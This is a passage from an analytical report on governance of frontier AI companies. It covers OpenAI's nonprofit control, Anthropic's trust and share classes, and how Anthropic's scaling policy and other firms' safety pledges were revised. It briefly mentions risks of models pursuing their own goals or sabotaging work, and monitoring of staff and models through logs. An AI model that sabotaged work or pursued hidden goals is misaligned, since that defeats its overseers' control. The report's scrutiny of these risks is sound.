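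The second reading explains the events of 2025 better. If investors could dictate the structure, the nonprofit should have lost its control along with the cap. But the sceptic is right about the money and has a good case about the safety powers. Investors may have accepted the Foundation's control because they expected a board made up mostly of the company's own directors to use it gently. Two delays of unknown length are consistent with that expectation, and no case has come to light in which the committee stopped something the company badly wanted, which would contradict it.

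The planned sale of shares to the public may be a harder test. In September Altman ruled out a sale in 2026 and, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026), gave safety as a reason. Investors were also less enthusiastic than OpenAI had hoped. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company had wanted to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but now seeks at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It had reportedly raised $11 billion by early November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). If the next investors ask for a vote on who runs the company, the Foundation can refuse, but most of the directors deciding will also be responsible for a company that needs the money.

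## Anthropic: whether a trust can hold a public company to its purpose

Most of the people who control OpenAI's charity also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Anthropic tried to avoid that overlap by giving oversight to separate trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic has also gone public, a step OpenAI has put off. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they opened at $111.50, against an offer price of $83, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion.

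Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company thought being a public benefit corporation was insufficient, because that legal form doesn't make directors answer to the public. Shareholders normally elect directors and can replace them. If a body that cares about the company's purpose elects them instead, a director can protect that purpose at the shareholders' expense and keep the job.

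### Who votes on what

Anthropic has five classes of stock, and the public can buy only one. Lichtenberg (2026) gives most of the details in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Any claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including the founders | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
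| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | The election and removal of a majority of directors | No |

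*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote for the other three seats, so they can elect their candidates even if every public shareholder votes against them.

The founders' extra votes are new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described them as a way to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Anthropic's own explanation, quoted in the Reuters article *Who controls powerful AI?* on KSL, is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

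Selling more stock doesn't dilute the votes of either special share, but a majority of the founders must agree on how to vote theirs, the Class F share. If they can't, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to ordinary shareholders. For example, if 60 percent of the Class A votes favour a proposal, the founders' 50.1 percent also splits 60 to 40, and the proposal passes.

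The founders' control ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven still at the company. Each founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and still have a say. Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups that serve three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors will face election each year. The trust's share has no end date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. For now, the founders probably have more influence than their three seats alone give them, because Dario Amodei is chief executive and Daniela Amodei chairs the board.

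### Who can change the trust

From the beginning, a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the trust without the trustees' agreement. The trust's designers called this "a kind of failsafe" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The size of that majority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. The trustees could also agree on a change with the shareholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board.

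*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders could not judge this failsafe without knowing how large a majority of stockholders was needed to overrule the trustees. If Amazon and Google owned enough of the company, they might be able to do so in pursuit of profit. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later reported some of the missing rules. The last stage of the trust's powers took effect in November 2024. For a year after that, one way to change the trust required support from the holders of most of the founders' voting stock, as well as from other investors.

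The 2026 filing weakens the objection about Amazon and Google, whose Class N shares generally carry no votes. Amazon's stake also may not exceed 12 percent, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Anthropic published the trust agreement with the filing, which was three years late but answers much of the complaint about secrecy.

But the founders and employees can overrule the trust together, as Mowshowitz noted. Requiring the employees' agreement matters because the founders would have an interest in removing trustees who opposed them. How much this protects the trust depends on how large a majority of employees must agree and whether employees want something different from the founders.

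Founders and employees both own a lot of stock. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. If investors disliked the trust enough that abolishing it would raise the share price by 5 percent, each founder's stake would gain $1 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, so each would keep $200 million of that gain and the rest would go to their chosen causes. An employee with $5 million of stock would gain $250,000.

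Today's employees would probably refuse such a deal if the trust were holding back a model they considered dangerous. Many reportedly already have doubts about releasing the strongest models. But the company is growing quickly, and people who join a famous public company may care less about its original purpose than those who joined a risky start-up, so a later vote under the same rule could go differently.

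### Who can go to court

Delaware's corporate law doesn't specify how much weight the directors of a public benefit corporation should give to each of the three interests they must balance. Directors meet their duty when deciding on the balance if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. They can use this rule to defend either delaying a model for safety or releasing it after reading a careful report.

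Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance. In a listed company they need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For Anthropic the lower figure is $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price, so many investors could bring a case, though few could expect to win. Someone harmed by a model cannot sue under this duty, though they might have other grounds.

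Enforcing the trust agreement is much harder for outsiders. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that an investor or group must hold at least 10 percent of a defined pool of votes continuously for a year, and keep at least that share until the litigation ends. The pool excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares the trustees own. If the shares in the pool were worth $1 trillion, the investors would need $100 billion of stock. Someone who bought their first shares when trading began could not qualify before November 2027.

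The trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share can each enforce the agreement without meeting that threshold. This avoids one of the problems at Ben & Jerry's, where the guardians of the mission mostly had no right to sue on the company's behalf. A problem remains if the trustees neglect their job, because the other parties with easy access to a court would be the company and its founders, whom the trustees are supposed to watch. OpenAI's charity answers to two attorneys general, but Anthropic was never a charity, so no state official has the same responsibility for its purpose.

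### A risky release at the end of a quarter

Suppose Anthropic has a new model ready in the last month of a quarter. Releasing it would bring in $3 billion and let the company meet its revenue target. Tests suggest the model might give attackers more help than the safeguards can block, and the safety staff want three more months before release.

| Who | What they can do | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
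| Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous hacking abilities | Report the danger | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the safety policy | Decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether to proceed | The board, and sometimes the trust |
| Board of directors | Order a delay or dismiss the chief executive | The trust and the founders, by replacing the directors they elect |
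| The trust | Refuse approval in one kind of case, or replace its directors | The founders and employees, by changing the trust |
| Outside shareholders | Complain, sell or sue | Nobody needs to, since they can't stop a release directly |

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision unless the board steps in. Two outside directors, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, sit on the board's safety and risk committee. The committee helps oversee model safety, but that is different from having to approve each model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the filing to defer to the board on releases.

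The trust can't directly order Anthropic to delay a model release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the company's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the board and change its members, but appointing a director takes far longer than releasing a model.

The exception concerns marginal risk, the danger that one developer's model adds to the danger other developers' models already pose. If the case for release relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models make the extra danger small, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report, so either can block the release by refusing. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as opaque but able to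 stop company decisions, which is a fair description in this kind of case.

The rule covers the situation where competition is most likely to make a careful company less careful. "Somebody else will release it anyway" is an easy argument to accept when a quarter's revenue depends on the release, and the trustees have no revenue to lose. But management writes the report, and if it argues that Anthropic's own safeguards are good enough, it doesn't need the trust's approval, even if the comparison with rivals is what persuaded everyone. Sharma asks who ensures that the required approvals come before the release, and how the company would settle a disagreement between its management, board and trust.

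Determined trustees could still try to stop the release through the board, where four of seven votes are enough. But one of the trust's four seats carries additional approval requirements, so the trustees can be sure of filling only three by themselves. Those three votes would not be enough if the other four directors wanted the release.

The last stage of the trust's powers, which let it choose a majority of the board, took effect in November 2024, but its directors became a majority only when Narasimhan joined in April 2026. They lost that majority a few weeks later, in May, when one of the other three, Jay Kreps, resigned. The trust had still not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post (loops, 2026), so it had no more than three directors on the board for much of the year.

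With the seat empty, the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split over a release he supported, he could have cast the deciding vote. The trustees could have removed this weakness by appointing someone, but they were slow to do so. People preparing for an urgent confrontation with management are unlikely to have left the seat empty for months.

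### The people on the trust

Five trustees are supposed to hold this power, and four were in place when Anthropic filed. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have, but none of these four built a career in it. Paul Christiano, an original trustee who did build his career in AI safety, left in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

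Mowshowitz says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". AI safety expertise matters less for choosing directors and supporting them under pressure, which mainly take judgement and independence. Bernanke spent eight years chairing the Federal Reserve, which is supposed to be independent of politicians. Shah defended Fontaine's appointment by saying that the trust needed his security experience as AI became more powerful. But to evaluate a report on marginal risk, the trustees have to judge how dangerous two models are and how much risk one adds to the other. Trustees who can't assess that themselves will depend on advice, and most of the people who know Anthropic's models best work for Anthropic.

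The trustees' independence has limits too. They serve one-year terms and choose their successors, so management can't dismiss them. But they consult Anthropic on those choices, and the founders helped select the first group. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The short terms add to the risk, because a trustee who wanted a fight over safety would soon need the other trustees' support to stay.

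Turnover can also leave a trust inexperienced. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust. By late October Cuéllar was no longer a trustee, Bernanke had served for about four months and Stubbs had just arrived. Half of the trustees in office had therefore known the company's inside workings for less than six months, while management has known the company since its founding.

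Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats the company as a "controlled company" and does not require its nominating committee to be independent. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trustees can still refuse to elect anyone the committee suggests, but a founder now has a formal role in recruiting the directors who are supposed to supervise the founders.

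### What the share sale changes

Anthropic could afford to delay a model. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz puts at 45 percent, or about $5.2 billion, more than in the previous quarter. Sharma suggests that companies work out how a 90-day delay would affect their finances. If such a delay prevented another increase of that size, the lost revenue would equal about 4 percent of the $131 billion in cash that Anthropic had when it filed.

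Its contracts could make the delay more expensive. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Suppose that postponing a model lost Anthropic $3 billion of sales and created a 10 percent chance of losing the $30 billion. The expected loss would double to $6 billion. Anthropic also pays for chips with $42 billion of notes connected with the chip maker Broadcom. The notes carry 9 percent interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If the full amount were outstanding for five years, it would grow to about $65 billion. This arrangement lowers Anthropic's payments now but leaves later managers with a larger debt, so a future board may have less freedom to wait than this one does.

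The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Investors who lose patience can't vote out the board, but they can sell their shares. If the company were worth $1.5 trillion and its shares fell 5 percent after a delayed release, shareholders would lose $75 billion on paper. Part of that loss would fall on the staff and founders, who together can change the trust. A lower share price would also make it harder to recruit people by offering them shares or to raise more money.

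The sale may, however, make some employees more independent. Staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Before the listing, an employee who resigned or made trouble over a dangerous model might have been risking most of their savings. Someone who has already sold a few million dollars of stock can more easily afford to act on their principles, but they can also afford to retire, which would end their influence inside the company.

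Anthropic set aside about 5 percent of its stock, worth some $70 billion at the offer price, for a public benefit fund. The fund could do a great deal of good, but its shares have no votes and its money doesn't give anyone a right to stop a release. If anything, people who look forward to spending the money have a reason to want the share price to rise.

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, discussed the structure with Frazier, who summarised the conversation in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10* (Frazier, 2026). They asked what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit, drawing on Tallarita's research on stakeholder governance and unequal voting rights. Tallarita and Lucian Bebchuk studied the companies that signed the Business Roundtable's pledge, where shareholders went on electing the directors. Anthropic has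 gone further by changing who elects most of its directors. But trustees with no financial stake could still choose directors who have one, and the directors would have to vote for the delay.

### Whether the trust has ever said no

There is no public record of the trust overruling Anthropic's management. It has appointed directors and trustees and advised the company, but there are no reports of it blocking a release, removing a director over safety or refusing to approve a risk report. It also did not publicly object when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, although the company had to consult it on that change.

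The trustees may have agreed with that decision, or with every other important decision so far. They may also have changed some plans in private. Anthropic has to tell them in advance about certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and outsiders would not see a private warning at that stage. OpenAI's safety committee looked equally inactive until its chair testified in court that it had twice asked for a delay.

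Still, the most likely explanation for three years of silence is that the trustees have not yet wanted to stop anything that management badly wanted to do. For much of that time the trust lacked a board majority, and it was slow to use the appointments it had. Its designers called it a "modest experiment" in 2023, and that is still a fair description. Public shareholders have little power to remove it, but it is less well protected against the founders and staff, and nobody outside has seen it disagree with them.

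## Whether written safety pledges hold when they become costly

The trust's strongest power over a release is its right to refuse approval of certain risk reports. That right comes from Anthropic's safety framework, and under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the board can change the framework after consulting the trust, even if the trust objects. Most AI safety pledges share this weakness, because the company that makes them can rewrite them. Anthropic's policy has the longest record of any safety framework, and it is fairly clear from that record how the company has used its power to rewrite the policy.

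### The promise and its exits

In 2023 Anthropic sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet the level a model required. ASL-2 covered the models of the time and ASL-3 the next step up, but ASL-4 and above were largely undefined. Anthropic later wrote that it could have defined those higher levels with easy requirements, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

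Williams and Freund point out that even the first version of the promise let Anthropic loosen its restrictions, though only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop. Version 2, from October 2024, was much less strict. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In return, Anthropic would make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

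Competitive industries normally include rivals with weaker safeguards, so from late 2024 the pause depended heavily on what rivals did. Few outsiders seem to have noticed this. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

METR, which helped to invent these policies, originally proposed a stronger deterrent to using an escape clause. A company that used one would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Few chief executives would want to say that, especially before a share sale.

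### Rules that changed as they came due

After the policy's first year, Anthropic published four ways it had failed to follow the policy. One round of tests had finished three days late. Staff had replaced some test tasks without first changing the policy, and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, they hadn't designed the tests to provide the required safety margin, which was meant to give warning well before a model became dangerous.

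These were minor slips, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. But it responded to two of them by loosening the rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, and replaced the fixed margin with an informal estimate of how fast models would improve. Both changes had plausible reasons. A careful test twice a year may be better than a rushed one every quarter, and nobody could measure the margin with confidence.

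Two changes in the spring of 2025 came closer to a deadline. In March, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or any employee working for a foreign state. Eight days later it activated ASL-3 for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk at this level came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. That may well be right, but an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic narrowed the standard because of this argument or because the deadline was close.

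Something similar happened in February 2026, when the policy still had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have required the company to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it abolished the threshold and kept only a much higher one. However, it had already promised separate reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, and it published one for Opus 4.6, so it continued to do part of the work after the policy stopped requiring it.

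### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The unconditional commitments are fairly modest. Anthropic will maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, and it will report on its models' capacity for sabotage. Once AI greatly speeds up AI research, the company will also pursue ambitious security projects, keep central logs of all critical development work, and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

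The general promise to pause disappeared, and the more demanding measures became recommendations for the industry. These measures include security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves, and controls to prevent even a company's own chief executive from misusing its models.

Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. The change affects future models. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict requirements and could relax them if rivals were careless. It now starts with looser requirements and tightens them if rivals are careful or far behind. The table compares the two policies for a model capable enough to trigger the strictest requirements.

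| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it has a strong safety case or loses its lead |
| All those close to one have strong safeguards | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs |
| One of them lacks equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | No duty to delay |
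| It can't tell | Pause until the safeguards are ready | No duty to delay |

The last row probably matters most, because Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to know which situation it is in, and developers increasingly keep their strongest models private. When Anthropic lacks information about its rivals, version 3 leaves it free to continue, whereas version 2 kept the strict rule in force.

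Two new kinds of document partly replace the pause. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that covers its public models and the riskier internal ones, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it describes as "not hard commitments".

Later versions have tightened some commitments and loosened others. In April Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see the fully unredacted report and required only that at least 200 employees see it, saying some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

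Anthropic has a good record on its Roadmap so far. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October, nearly three months early, the company met its goal of building a system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its outside bug bounty hunters combined. Anthropic was only moderately confident of success when it set this goal, so meeting it was more than a formality. But the company chooses its own goals, aims for achievable ones and grades the results itself.

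### What the old policy did inside the company

Karnofsky's main evidence that the old policy worked is that it got staff to cooperate on defending against jailbreaks. Anthropic needed filters that screened what users asked and what the model answered. Engineers had to build these into the product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners selling Claude on their own platforms ran the same filters. Some of these people disagreed about what was dangerous, but the policy settled that the work would be done.

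After Anthropic published an account of its ASL-3 safeguards, staff who considered relaxing a filter would point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report. They could still make the change, but they had to be willing to defend it.

Karnofsky is less sure that all this effort was worthwhile, because the company might have used the same attention to get weaker protection against a wider range of dangers. He also sees mixed effects on security. The policy helped the company build up its security staff, which he thinks was good, but also led it to concentrate on a few measures, such as limiting how fast data can leave its systems.

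His evidence against the old policy is the pressure to conclude that models fell short of its thresholds. That pressure was evidently weaker in May 2025, when Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards without knowing whether they were necessary. Anthropic was nearly ready to apply them and the burden was reasonable, whereas the next level could have meant stopping work for years. The same company, with much the same people, was therefore more willing to assume that safeguards were needed when applying them caused little disruption. A very severe penalty can weaken a rule if the people who would suffer it also decide whether the rule applies.

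### Whether it was ever a commitment

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that Anthropic had committed to nothing if it could change the commitment at any time. He says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was a binding commitment and that he should hold the company to it. In his view, Anthropic would pause only if its leadership thought pausing was a good idea, a condition the policy never stated. If they didn't, he argues, they would change the policy.

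Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had publicly defended the policy, replied that the text did make clear when the company would pause, and that whether the company might later change the text was a separate question. He also said the plan had always depended on governments turning such policies into regulation. He now considered that extremely unlikely, so he agreed that people should expect less from the policies, and he saw version 3 as a switch to a strategy based on transparency.

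Hubinger explains what the policy was for but doesn't answer Habryka's complaint about what staff told people. The two accounts are compatible, since the policy's designers may have seen it as a first draft of regulation while some of their colleagues described it as a vow. Another critic wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pause promise. Karnofsky accepts that this is probably partly true, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what or who relied on it. He adds that anyone should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically.

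If people did join because of the promise, Anthropic benefited from it early and withdrew it before making the sacrifices it required, which is the problem Kydland and Prescott described. Withdrawing it seems to have done the company only modest harm. Anthropic lost the trust of some of its allies, and several prominent safety researchers have since broken with it, although largely over how fast it is pushing AI research. Nine months after the change, it completed the largest share sale in history.

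Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because they thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They later became more positive. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the third option because the escape clause would have tempted the company to understate how much risk its own models added.

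They were also less worried than other critics because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. That is a reasonable defence of the revision, but it means two specialists in these policies already doubted the most important promise in the best-known policy. They suggest commitments that Anthropic could easily have added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals and a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability. They also worry that companies that copied Anthropic's framework may now weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports.

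### A pause without a promise

The old promise might have taken effect in November 2026, when Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The threshold is roughly the point at which AI's contribution doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models, and said that its newest released model had probably not met the threshold by itself.

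For months it had been hard to tell whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

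Before version 3.0, reaching a similar threshold would have required the defences against state-backed hackers that Karnofsky thought unachievable without a long slowdown. The current policy requires Anthropic to pursue its security and monitoring projects and publish its findings. Karnofsky had predicted that companies would be more honest about danger if admitting it had milder consequences for them, and Anthropic's statement fits that prediction. But Anthropic also had a legal reason to disclose the risk, because it was selling shares and investors can sue a company that hides a known risk from them. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

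The conditional promises in version 3 apply to models that cross this threshold. If Anthropic had clear evidence that no rival would soon have such a model, it would have to delay until it could make a strong case for safety. This condition is unlikely to be met soon, since Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic still postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay saying that the company wanted time to protect the model better from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. If Anthropic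 were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead.

Anthropic also held back other work. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security.

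Nine months after it withdrew its promise to pause, Anthropic chose to pause for six weeks. This supports the view that leaders' intentions matter, and it is evidence against the belief that a company would never slow down alone. But the pause is far shorter than the one Karnofsky thought the old policy might require. Anthropic also set the length itself, and will decide in January whether it has made enough progress. Investors did not seem to mind, since the shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement. The company was also under pressure. Earlier in the month, more than 100 people had protested outside its offices, and a coalition of critics had declared that it was not a safe AI lab.

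The announcement also roughly indicates how much further Anthropic would go if its rivals had to follow. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period, perhaps of 60 to 90 days, before a developer can use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait, so the legal one would be about four to six times as long.

Amodei also wrote in the essay that he believes AI can be built safely, but that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This new promise is broader than the one Anthropic withdrew, but it sets no threshold or test, and nobody outside the company would judge when to stop.

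### Promises at other companies

OpenAI added its own escape clause in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind likewise said in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether the rest of the field adopted them.

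Clauses like these are sensible for each company but can let the least careful one set the standard. Suppose three developers' safeguards rate 9, 8 and 4 out of 10, and the first two have promised only to stay one point above the least careful developer. Both can drop to 5 without breaking their word. Anthropic has a clause that could instead raise the standard. If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match with similar effort, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay a model to do so.

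Still, OpenAI's framework affected its conduct in August 2026. The company briefly delayed Astra, one of the few times a developer has held back a major product and cited a threshold it had written down beforehand.

OpenAI did worse with a promise about resources. In July 2023 it set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, that amount would be only 2.5 percent of the total by the fourth year. Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received its share and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that it had been struggling for computing power.

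OpenAI's 20 percent computing pledge to its safety team failed differently from the pledge to pause. OpenAI never specified how it would measure the 20 percent or when the team would get it, so it could fall short without amending the pledge. Chips used for safety research can't train or run a product at the same time, so the team competed for them with the rest of the company every day. Outsiders learned the result only when people left the company.

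Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons lasted longer. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. Later that year it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might not have won the contract even without the pledge.

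In February 2025 Google removed the ban. Its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, and a colleague wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. By then military demand for AI had grown, and Google's rivals were already selling to the Pentagon. The employees who had pressed Google into adopting the ban in 2018 had less influence after several rounds of layoffs. The pledge held for nearly seven years, probably because until then breaking it would have caused more trouble inside Google than keeping it.

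### How outsiders have scored the companies

These cases made the news, so they may not be typical. Two studies have tried to be more systematic. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what their models could do. Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), turned these commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and graded each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

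The sixteen companies scored 53 percent on average, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent. Eleven scored zero, and the other five averaged about 54 percent. A company that scored zero may have had good security without disclosing it, so the scores are better evidence of how little outsiders can verify than of how many promises the companies broke.

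At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and a few more joined later. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. By early 2026, twelve companies had published a framework, some of them late. xAI published a draft on time and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six.

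*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Hardly any of the companies clearly specified the capability level at which they would pause development, although this was one of their main promises in Seoul.

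The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since these frameworks were only a year or two old and other industries have had decades to develop theirs. The study also graded only what the companies wrote, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents promise. But a breach of a vague framework is almost impossible to prove, so a company with a poor score is less likely to be held to its promises.

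### Which promises lasted

| Promise | What keeping it required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards against misuse | Much staff time, and some annoyed customers | Kept since May 2025 |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 security | Protection against a wider range of insiders | Narrowed eight days before it applied |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Possibly years without a new model | Withdrawn about nine months before a similar threshold was met |
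| Anthropic: Roadmap goal on finding jailbreaks | A research project | Met early |
| OpenAI: extra safeguards at the "critical" level | A short delay to a major model | Kept in August 2026 |
| OpenAI: 20 percent of computing power | Chips that products also needed | Reportedly never delivered |
| Google: no AI for weapons | Military contracts | Kept for nearly seven years, then withdrawn |

Companies kept the promises that took only staff time or a few weeks. These promises did constrain them, since some of the work would probably not have happened otherwise. Companies withdrew or failed to deliver the promises that would have meant giving up years, a large share of their chips or a growing market. Anthropic and Google made their biggest changes openly and gave reasons, so a list of broken promises would omit those changes.

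Money doesn't explain everything in the table. Google's ban lasted as long as its staff were willing to fight for it, and Anthropic's delay in November went beyond what its policy required. But each company could change its promises without the consent of anyone outside its management and board.

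## Whether outside enforcement can supply what companies cannot

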